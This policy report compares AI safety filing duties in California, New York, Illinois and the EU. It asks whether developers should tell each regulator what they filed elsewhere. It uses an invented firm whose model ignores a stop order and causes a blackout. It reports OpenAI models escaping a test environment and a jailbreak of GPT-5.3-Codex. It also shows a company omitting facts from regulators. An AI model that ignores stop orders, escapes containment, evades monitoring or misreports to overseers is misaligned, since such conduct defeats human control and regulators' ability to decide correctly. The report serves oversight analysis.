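# Should AI developers have to tell each regulator what they have filed with the others?

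## What safety submissions do AI developers make, and to whom?

The companies that train the most capable general AI models now send safety information about them to several public authorities, including those in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union. Unless a company tells each authority what it has filed with the others, one regulator may base its decisions on a less detailed or different account of a model than another has.

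In this report, a safety submission is any document or statement about the safety of an AI system that a developer gives to a public authority, whether the law requires it or the company volunteers it. Almost all such submissions are recent. Until 2025, frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, wrote and published safety policies voluntarily. The European Union's legal duties began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's follow on 1 January 2027. Many submissions are confidential, so the public can read what the laws require companies to file but mostly can't see what companies have written.

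### What developers hand over

The most general document is the safety framework, a company's written policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the first of the American state laws to take effect, lists ten matters that a framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy can use to run the model). A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models and changes slowly. The company must review it at least once a year, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a fine, even though it wrote the commitments itself.

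A model report covers a single model around the time of its release. The state laws call it a transparency report, and every frontier developer must publish the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. They can include all of this in a system card, the long technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

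The European model report goes to the regulator and differs from the Californian transparency report, despite the similar name. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and keeps a comparison of the four laws, the European report must describe the model's architecture and capabilities and justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. That makes it close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. A Californian transparency report must summarise assessments and their results, but no clause requires the company to use them to argue for a conclusion.

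Developers also use their own models, often before anyone outside the company can, so the state laws require a periodic summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that results from internal use, normally every three months. The word "any" means that a company has to summarise the assessments it has made, but the clause sets no minimum number and no method. How much a regulator learns each quarter therefore depends on how often the company's own framework requires an assessment.

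An incident report tells an authority about a harmful or dangerous event involving a model. Here the definitions matter a good deal, and in the state laws they rest on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. From there the California Legislature defined four kinds of "critical safety incident":

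- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

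The deception clause is the only one that does not require actual harm. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, the theft alone is not a reportable incident in any of the three states. The European rules treat the same theft as a serious incident, which developers must report within five days.

Model access differs from the other submissions because the developer lets government testers use the system itself and draw their own conclusions. It still involves statements to an authority, because testers need to know which version they have, which safeguards are switched on and what the company has already found. For much of this, they have to take the developer's word.

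### Three state laws from one template

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The three laws have nearly identical wording. All define a frontier developer as one that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

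Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a big enough model must report critical safety incidents in all three states even if its revenue is modest, but the penalty clauses set fines only for large developers. All three laws also ban every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and again only large developers face fines. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

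In California, developers file with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for reporting critical safety incidents and submitting the periodic summaries on internal use. Developers don't have to file the framework or the transparency report there, only post them on their own websites. California's confidential file on a developer may therefore be quite thin, with only some quarterly summaries and any incident reports.

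Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Cal OES must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals, and the first is due on 1 January 2027. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which could matter for companies with defence work.

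New York's law is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, after amendments that moved it closer to California's law. Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, lists the deadline for reporting incidents among the most notable remaining differences. New York allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days. New York's period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define "discovering".

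The two states' requirements also differ in smaller ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten matters, while a Californian one must describe how it "approaches" them. California lets a developer set its own reasonable schedule for the summaries on internal use if it communicates the schedule in writing, while New York requires the regulator to agree to the schedule.

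That regulator is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The Paypers, a trade publication, calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. It reports that the state has opened a portal where large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027. To register, a developer files a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, main owners and three contact people. The statement does not cover safety, but a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current one. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and the penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. Failing to publish, report or follow the framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first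 violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

DIGIT also has a general power to make rules, which Cal OES mostly lacks. The New York State Senate named some rules that DIGIT may consider, such as requiring companies to submit their frameworks or give further information after an incident. The Paypers reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT on reviewing frameworks. If that goes ahead, New York will have staff who read these documents critically, which the law alone does not guarantee.

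Illinois went furthest of the three states. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to two recipients, the Attorney General and the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It requires a disclosure statement like New York's, renewed yearly, and sets the same fines as New York. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires the summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable.

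Illinois differs from the other jurisdictions in requiring an audit. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with its duties on frameworks and reports. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the law, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both state authorities. If the authorities ask for access to the report, they also receive it with redactions. METR calls this a procedural audit, and the law's text supports that description, because it directs the auditor to check whether the company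 followed its framework but not to judge whether the models are safe.

Law firms have given different dates for when transparency reporting begins under the Illinois law. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, put the start in 2028. Wilson Sonsini lists only frameworks and audits for that year. The enacted text supports Wilson Sonsini's reading, since it gives the date 1 January 2028 in the subsections on frameworks and audits but not in the one on transparency reports. The difference matters little in practice, because a developer that publishes a report for California will already have most of what Illinois requires.

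### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and has no revenue test. It covers models that a company has put, or will put, on the European market. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

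The Act gives little detail about what comes next. The Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice explains how a developer can comply. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, but Meta has not. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the Act by other adequate means. According to Commission guidance reproduced in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the company should explain its measures, for instance by comparing them with the Code's point by point, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Not signing changes the form of a company's filings but probably does not reduce their number.

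A signatory to the Code gives the AI Office its framework, and then a model report before it places a new model on the EU market. It must also have independent external evaluators test the model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. The Code recommends giving these evaluators at least twenty business days of access. The public sees less than in the United States, because a signatory has to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

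The lists of risks also differ. The Code and the state laws both cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws do not.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. According to METR's comparison, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must also send an intermediate report at least every four weeks, followed by a final report within 60 days of resolution. The reports must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective measures. The state laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. On the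 reporting forms, developers must also state whether the incident involved internal use.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with yearly revenue of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million, much more than the American penalties.

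### Voluntary testing by governments

No US statute requires AI developers to let the federal government test a model before release. Federal testing relies instead on agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has similar arrangements with developers. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, and published accounts of both exercises. They examined, among other things, how much the models could help with biological and cyber attacks.

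Such testing can give a government a closer look than any state regulator gets from a written summary. But it leaves much more to the developer's discretion, because the law sets no deadline for access and no penalty for refusing it, and a company can leave the arrangement.

The federal government has so far kept to a voluntary approach. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes an executive order that adopts a voluntary safety standard for frontier models, broadly similar to the state laws. It also describes a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, which would apply the states' approach nationwide and suspend certain state laws on AI development for three years. New York and Illinois, like California, allow for a federal incident-reporting standard to substitute for their own, but Davis Polk noted that none was available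 as of May 2026.

The table sets the regimes side by side as they stand in December 2026.

| Regime | Who files | What, and with whom | When | What is public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Incident reports and internal-use summaries to Cal OES | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at risk. Summaries: every 3 months | Framework and transparency report, on the company's website, with redactions | $1 million per violation |
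| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | As in California | Disclosure statement, incident reports and internal-use summaries to DIGIT | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 as in California. Summaries: every 3 months. Statement: before operating, then every 2 years | As in California, plus a list of registered developers | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures |
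| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028) | As in California | Incident reports to the Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General; disclosure statement and internal-use summaries to the Agency; redacted audit report to both | Incidents: 72 hours, or 24 as in California. Summaries: every 3 months. Statement: yearly. Audit report: 30 days after receipt | As in New York, plus an audit summary and the redacted audit report | As in New York |
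| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026) | Developers above 10^25 operations with a model on the EU market | Notification to the Commission; framework, model report and incident reports to the AI Office | Notification: 2 weeks. Model report: before the model goes on the market. Incidents: 2 to 15 days, then follow-ups | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
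| United States, CAISI | Developers with an agreement | Model access for testers | As agreed | What the center or the company chooses to publish | None |
| United Kingdom, AI Security Institute | Developers that choose to take part | Model access for testers | As agreed | What the institute or the company chooses to publish | None |

### One release and one incident

Larkfield, an invented company, had $900 million in revenue in 2026 and has just trained its first model above 10^26 operations. It has offices in San Francisco and New York and customers in Illinois and across the EU. It has signed the European Code, and it lets both government institutes test its models. It will release the new model on Monday, 1 March 2027.

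Larkfield must send disclosure statements to New York and Illinois and a notification to the Commission, three filings that have little to do with safety. It then sends the AI Office its framework and, before European customers can use the model, the model report. It gives CAISI and the British institute access for testing. Larkfield also posts a framework and a transparency report on its own website. If carefully worded and formatted, these two documents can serve all three states, and no state requires the company to file either of them. The first summaries of risk from internal use are due at the end of March, one each for California, New York and Illinois, which brings the release to ten filings. In 2028 the Illinois audit would add two more, one copy for each state authority.

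On Monday, 3 May, Larkfield learns that its model, working as an agent for a Spanish electricity company, kept going after its operator told it to stop, cutting the power to part of a city. The power is back, but two people were injured in the dark. Because the loss of control led to injuries, this counts as a critical safety incident in the three states. In the EU, the blackout counts as a disruption of critical infrastructure if it was serious enough.

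Larkfield must report to the AI Office by Wednesday, 5 May, to New York's office and the two Illinois authorities by Thursday, 6 May, and to California by 18 May, which makes five reports. By 18 May, its engineers may understand the event quite differently than they did on 5 May. If lives had still been in danger, the company would also have had to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. If Larkfield needs ten more weeks to find and fix the cause, it will send the AI Office two intermediate reports in that time and a final one by 10 September, bringing the total to eight filings.

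Larkfield has made eighteen filings to seven authorities, fifteen of them about safety, over one model and one incident in Spain. By mid-September the AI Office has an analysis of the root cause. The three states may still have only what Larkfield wrote in the first fortnight, because in all three a developer that learns more after its first report "may" amend it but does not have to.

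## When do two submissions conflict, and when do they merely differ?

Larkfield's fifteen safety filings would differ from one another even if they were entirely honest. If developers had to disclose their parallel submissions, meaning filings on the same system or event sent to another authority at about the same time, regulators would see many such differences. Most would probably not matter, so regulators need a way to identify the ones that do.

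### How a safety case is built

Safety engineering offers a useful way to divide such documents into parts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the older terms claim, argument and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is the test results and other material that support it, and an argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. In these terms, an objective is the top-level claim, and the scope is the set of conditions in which the safety case holds.

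Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case. Its top claim is that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence consists of evaluation reports, expert consultations and outside testers' findings. The case covers a model that anyone with a free account can use, with an AI monitor that flags suspected misuse to staff. It expires once later training or better prompting has improved the model by more than a stated margin, and the developer must then prepare a new one.

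One submission can make a stronger claim than another, or leave out a test. One can assume that the safeguards are on and the other that they are off, or the two can describe different versions of the model. The arguments can also differ, which is easier to miss. If a developer argues to one authority that its model can't help build a weapon, and to another that its safeguards stop the model from helping, both may conclude that the risk is low. But the second authority will want to try to break the safeguards, and the first may see no reason to.

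Sometimes the filings contain no argument to compare. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published template that goes from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. A filing that consists of a score and a conclusion has the same gap, and a regulator comparing two such filings can't tell how the company got from the score to the conclusion in either.

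### Five ways for submissions to differ

Two submissions flatly contradict each other when their claims can't both be true of the same model in the same conditions. For example, a company might tell one authority that its model has never tried to switch off its monitoring, and tell another that the model tried twice in March. Such contradictions are easy to recognise, and they are probably rare because the company's lawyers can recognise them too.

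Leaving a result out of a filing is much easier than contradicting another filing. Both filings can be accurate even though one regulator hasn't seen a test that the other has. The company may not have intended to mislead anyone, because some forms require far less detail than others.

A company can also give two authorities the same evidence and draw a stronger conclusion for one of them. A small omission would be enough. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached its High threshold for cybersecurity, but that it could not rule this out. OpenAI published the two statements together, but a regulator who received only the first would worry less than one who received only the second.

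An older version that the company never updated can mislead even if nothing in it is false. Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case is a "through-life document", which engineers maintain from the start of development until they retire the system. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets its legal duties, OpenAI makes a similar promise for models under the EU AI Act. It will update the model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks no longer holds. The document contains no matching promise for models that fall only under California's law.

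Finally, two submissions can differ because two laws require different information. Only the European Code covers harmful manipulation, so a test for it belongs only in the European filing. Government testing of GPT-5.3-Codex differed in this way. OpenAI gave early access to both CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and gave the British testers an additional version with a blocking monitor switched on so that they could try to get past it. OpenAI published the arrangement, and testing whether safeguards work requires having them on.

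A difference between two submissions is harmless in itself only if it arises because the regulators ask different legal questions. A contradiction, omission, overstated conclusion or outdated version leaves one regulator with worse information, whatever the company intended.

### One test with two scores

Suppose the invented company Larkfield gives its model 100 tasks from realistic cyberattacks. The model completes 62% of them with its safeguards off and 8% with them on. Both figures are correct. The 62% measures what the model can do, and the 8% measures roughly what an ordinary customer could get it to do. Larkfield reports the 62% in its model report to the AI Office and the 8% in its quarterly summary to New York on internal use. Whether the two filings conflict depends on how each one describes its figure.

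| Wording for the AI Office | Wording for New York | How the two relate |
|---|---|---|
| "With safeguards off, the model completed 62% of the tasks." | "With safeguards on, the model completed 8% of the tasks. It completed far more with them off." | Compatible. New York lacks a figure but knows to ask for it. |
| The same | "With safeguards on, the model completed 8% of the tasks." | Both true. New York's version misleads by omission if its decision depends on what happens when the safeguards fail or are off. |
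| The same | "The model completed 8% of the tasks." | Misleading by omission. Readers will take 8% for the model's ability. |
| The same | "In no test did the model complete more than 8% of the tasks." | Contradiction |
| "The model could assist a serious attack if someone got round its safeguards." | "The model is not capable of assisting a serious attack." | Contradiction |

The wording in the second row is the hard case. New York asked about internal use, and if Larkfield's engineers run the model with its safeguards off, the 8% figure applies to a version they don't use. Even for customers, that figure holds only while the safeguards work. The British testers needed about ten hours of manual work to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of prohibited requests. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded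 on about 78% of a set of prohibited cyber requests.

Scoring rules can create the same gap. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so that a model doesn't look weak because it declined to answer. If Larkfield's model refused 60 of the 100 tasks with safeguards on and completed 8, it would score 68% under OpenAI's rule, rather than 8%. A second regulator can therefore learn little from a score unless the filing also gives the model version, the state of the safeguards and the treatment of refusals.

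### Why honest filers write different documents

Definitions of a very bad outcome vary widely. The state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the gravest dangers, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues use "catastrophic" for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths.

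Suppose a developer finds a realistic way for its model to help someone kill 200 people. The developer would have to treat this as a catastrophic risk in California, but in an assessment under a policy like OpenAI's, it could truthfully write that it had found no risk of severe harm. An official who compared the two documents might suspect a cover-up, though the developer had only applied two different definitions.

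Technical terms cause similar trouble. Lee and colleagues point out that two teams may mean substantially different things by "robustness claim". They are writing about different organisations, but a company could have the same problem if separate teams prepare its European and American filings.

OpenAI has dealt with part of this by writing one document for two authorities. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, OpenAI (2026) uses "systemic risk" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones, and warns that the *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently. The two authorities probably still don't hold the same text, because the document is OpenAI's full framework for California but only the public summary of a framework that the AI Office receives for the EU. The longer version is not public, so outsiders can't check whether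 it differs in substance.

### One framework, two readings

Two authorities can also hold the same text and disagree about what it commits the company to. Such a disagreement became public in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused the company of breaking its own safety framework and therefore California's law.

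The dispute is about one row of a table in the *Preparedness Framework*. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, does include a condition. OpenAI explains there that a model able to get past its sandboxes and monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

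*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by The Midas Project, argues that the High rating alone should have triggered the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when a model also has long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In a note in the system card, OpenAI conceded that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, disagreed, saying of the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

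OpenAI's reading has some support, since the column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and the risk in question does involve autonomy. But a separate table in the framework already requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the line in the cyber row adds very little. On the wording alone, the Midas Project has the better case. The uncertainty dates back to at least April 2025, when *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cyber rating but qualified this with "probably".

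OpenAI wrote in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's work only afterwards, would not be adequate for a full safeguards report on internal deployment. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The card says in one place that cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and in another that OpenAI had no evidence of the autonomy that the dangerous scenario would require. Both can be true, since a model can improve and still fall short. But OpenAI treated uncertainty in opposite ways. It applied the High rating because it could not rule out the cyber capability, and it held back the misalignment safeguards because nobody had shown the autonomy.

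California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several experts now thought the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. One route to that level requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and even the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, conceded that the break-in might not qualify. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that by August the company was preparing a new version of the framework.

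If OpenAI had sent the *Preparedness Framework* to two regulators in January, a word-by-word comparison would have found no differences. The regulators could still have disagreed about whether a High rating required the safeguards. OpenAI explained how it interpreted its own promise only in a note about a single model, so a regulator would have needed that note as well as the framework.

### A test for material inconsistency

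A material inconsistency is a difference between two submissions that could change a regulator's decision and is not explained by the submissions answering different legal questions. A regulator with both documents can check for such a difference in three steps.

1. Put the two statements on the same footing. Check that they concern the same model version, safeguards, date, test and scoring rule, and that words such as "catastrophic" and "autonomy" mean the same in both. If the filings don't make this clear, ask the developer.
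2. Look at what each authority asked. If the information that one of them lacks has no bearing on its question, the legal questions explain the difference and the matter ends there.
3. Ask whether an official with the fuller account could reasonably have decided something else. "Decision" has to include requesting more information, opening an inquiry or seeking a fine, because the American states don't approve models before release and would otherwise have almost nothing to decide.

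Whether two submissions conflict does not depend on the developer's intentions, because an innocent omission can lead a regulator to the same mistake as a deliberate one. Intentions do matter for punishment.

The official can dismiss the 200-death scenario as a conflict at the first step, because the two documents use different definitions. But if Larkfield's engineers work with the safeguards off, its 8% remains a possible conflict, because New York asked about internal use and the 62% could well prompt an inquiry.

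A material inconsistency can also be lawful. Suppose Larkfield first blamed the blackout on a faulty switch at the Spanish company, then found in August that its model had ignored the order to stop. It would have to tell the AI Office, but it could leave the original explanation in its reports to all three states, where amendments are optional.

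## Have AI developers given different authorities different accounts?

At least one AI developer has. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), described the same accident to half a dozen authorities and left out the worst part in most cases. Cruise made self-driving cars rather than general AI models, but the public record of what it told each authority is unusually detailed because investigators read its internal messages.

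There is much less evidence about frontier developers. Nobody has shown publicly that one of them gave two authorities contradictory accounts. The closest case is OpenAI's in 2026, where the clearest discrepancy arose because the laws differ. OpenAI reported an event to the European Commission that, according to California's agency, did not count as a reportable incident in California.

### What Cruise knew by the morning

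On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in downtown San Francisco, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software registered a minor collision, and Cruise had designed the car to pull over somewhere safer after one. The car drove about another 20 feet with the woman underneath it, at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

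Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to find out what its staff had told the authorities. Cruise filed the firm's report with the state's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024), and Dan Luu, a software engineer, published notes on it. The first news stories had blamed Cruise's car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. The executives had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman, but it ended before Cruise's car dragged her.

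At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, wrote in an internal channel that the car had driven on another one or two car lengths. A colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under it then, and Wood replied that he believed so. By 6:28 am staff had a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the car dragging the pedestrian. At 6:45 the senior leaders discussed amending their statement to the press and decided not to. The press team kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact.

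More than 100 employees had received word of the dragging before Cruise held its first meeting with an official, at 10:05 that morning.

### What each authority heard

Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Staff would explain the second movement if officials asked about it, but would not raise it themselves. Wood played the video from his home computer over a bad connection.

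He began with the San Francisco mayor's transport adviser. The video ran twice, with interruptions. The adviser seems to have noticed that the car moved again, but did not ask why.

The 10:30 meeting was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA had asked Cruise to cover how the car behaved after the impact and whether its systems could detect that someone was trapped underneath. Cruise's staff had prepared an answer about the second movement. According to an employee's notes, one of the company's lawyers called the movement the "biggest issue candidly" and told the others they would need to explain it. In the meeting, the video froze or went black at key moments, and nobody gave the explanation. Someone later marked the prepared answer "Not discussed".

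Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA at 1:40 pm. An hour later it filed its first written report with the agency and left out the dragging, although the federal rule requires "post-crash details". Staff had edited the report with some care, for example changing "launching" to "deflecting" in the sentence about the Nissan and adding that the woman had passed "completely" through the Cruise car's lane. The paralegal who filed the second report on 11 October also left out the dragging, because nobody had said to add it. By then *Forbes* had published the story. Cruise first included the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 2 November.

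At 11:30 on the first morning, Cruise briefed the California Highway Patrol and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. The connection failed again, and again nobody mentioned the dragging. Officials from both agencies later told Cruise they did not believe they had seen the full video that day. Quinn Emanuel's forensic review could not determine which video Wood had played. On 10 October the DMV asked for a more complete video, and Cruise offered to show it by screen share. Three days later Cruise presented a nine-minute video from six cameras. The DMV explained it wanted the 45-second video, and Cruise uploaded it that afternoon. The DMV has said it first learned of the dragging from another government agency.

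The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers, got only a phone call. *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause* (Kong, 2023) gives the commission's side under penalty of perjury. Kong, its lead analyst for self-driving cars, took the call from a Cruise manager, who told her that the car had immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance. According to Kong, he neither mentioned the dragging nor offered her a video. Cruise employees contradicted this, telling Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to see the video. Kong's account has the advantage of being sworn, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview her. She also recalled asking Cruise on 18 October whether it had anything relevant to add. The manager still did not mention the dragging, but promised a video with the company's formal response, which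 arrived the next day.

The best-informed officials were from San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department, none of which issued Cruise's permits. At 3:30 pm on 3 October, Wood played them the full video several times without technical problems. They noticed the dragging themselves, and Cruise answered their questions about it.

| Authority | What Cruise said and showed on 3 October | When it had a clear record of the dragging |
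|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Video with interruptions; nothing said about the dragging | Adviser apparently noticed a second movement that day |
| NHTSA | Video with interruptions; nothing said, or written in that day's report | 3 October, when Cruise uploaded the video; 2 November in writing |
| DMV and Highway Patrol | A video with interruptions, perhaps not the full one; nothing said | 13 October, when Cruise uploaded the video |
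| CPUC | A phone call; nothing said; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered a video | 19 October, in reply to a formal request |
| City transport, police and fire | Clear video; discussion once officials asked | 3 October, in the meeting |

The DMV received the video ten days after NHTSA did, and the CPUC sixteen days after NHTSA. If Cruise had been required to tell the DMV what it was sending to NHTSA, a one-line entry listing a 45-second video from nine cameras, uploaded at 1:40 pm, would have let the DMV ask for it that afternoon. Copies of the written reports would have been useless or even misleading, since the first two gave NHTSA an incomplete account.

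California's two regulators did share information with each other. Kong recalled a meeting on 11 October at which DMV staff told her team that they were still trying to get a longer video. Her team informally learned the kind of thing a disclosure duty would have told them, but only because the two groups of officials happened to meet.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead them?

Quinn Emanuel started work on 25 October, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit. It collected more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and internal chats, and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Exponent, an engineering firm, separately analysed the technical causes of the accident.

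Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video in its briefings on 3 October. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence so far "does not establish" that leaders or employees set out to mislead regulators, which does not rule out that some did.

Some evidence supports Cruise. It uploaded the video to the federal regulator within hours and played it repeatedly to the police, which companies don't usually do with a video they want to hide. In the discussion before the NHTSA meeting, Cruise staff chose the full version partly so that nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball".

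The written reports are harder to excuse. A company lawyer later drafted an explanation that the report was meant only to notify NHTSA of the crash, and that the agency had already seen the video. Quinn Emanuel found this difficult to reconcile with the text of the rule. On 24 October Cruise also published a blog post claiming that it had "proactively" shared information, including the full video, with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA. Kong called this inaccurate for at least the CPUC, which received the video more than two weeks after the accident, and only after demanding information.

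The investigation had limits too. Cruise and GM were both clients of the law firm, which interviewed no regulators. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length and none of GM's, even though Cruise had finally told NHTSA about the dragging in writing "at the urging of GM". Smith thinks Cruise at some point began to mislead the public intentionally, whatever happened in the meetings with regulators.

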